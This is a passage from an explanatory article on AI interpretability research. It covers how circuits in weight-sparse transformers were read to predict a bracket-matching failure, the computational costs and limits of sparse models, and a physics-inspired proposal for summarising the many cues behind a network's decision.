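Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. From this description, the researchers predicted that the model would close a nested list with only one bracket if the list was long enough, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The full model did make this mistake. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment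 could also make it close a simple list with two brackets.

The averaging rule is therefore a shortcut. The researchers discovered its weakness by reading the circuit, and dense models of similar ability have the same weakness. Predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence of understanding than giving a plausible description of past decisions.

A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models.

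Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Removing more connections from a model of a given size also makes its predictions worse. Larger sparse models achieved a better balance between interpretability and prediction quality, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce interpretable versions of the most capable models.

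The tasks that Gao and colleagues explained in detail were also among the easiest. They chose three that looked simple and spent about a working day on each. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the bracket circuit had 283, and components left out of the description had another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also tried to link a sparse model to a dense one by training translations between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the dense model's answer as expected, but they describe these results as preliminary. They concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

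### Grouping cues

A decision with too many causes to list may still have an accurate summary. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cues in the vote concern water, and 130 of them support "waterbird" while 70 oppose it. The water cues then contribute a net 60 of the 100 votes by which "waterbird" won, and the phrase "the background looks like water" summarizes their combined effect.

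The summary is useful only if the details it omits don't matter. If most of the 130 votes came from reflections, a reader of the same phrase could wrongly conclude that the network also recognises water on a dull day. Greenspan and colleagues propose to adapt renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to move between fine and coarse descriptions. Each explanation would then come with a limit on how much the discarded details could change the result. Their paper is a research agenda, and they have not yet shown that such limits can be calculated for a real network.
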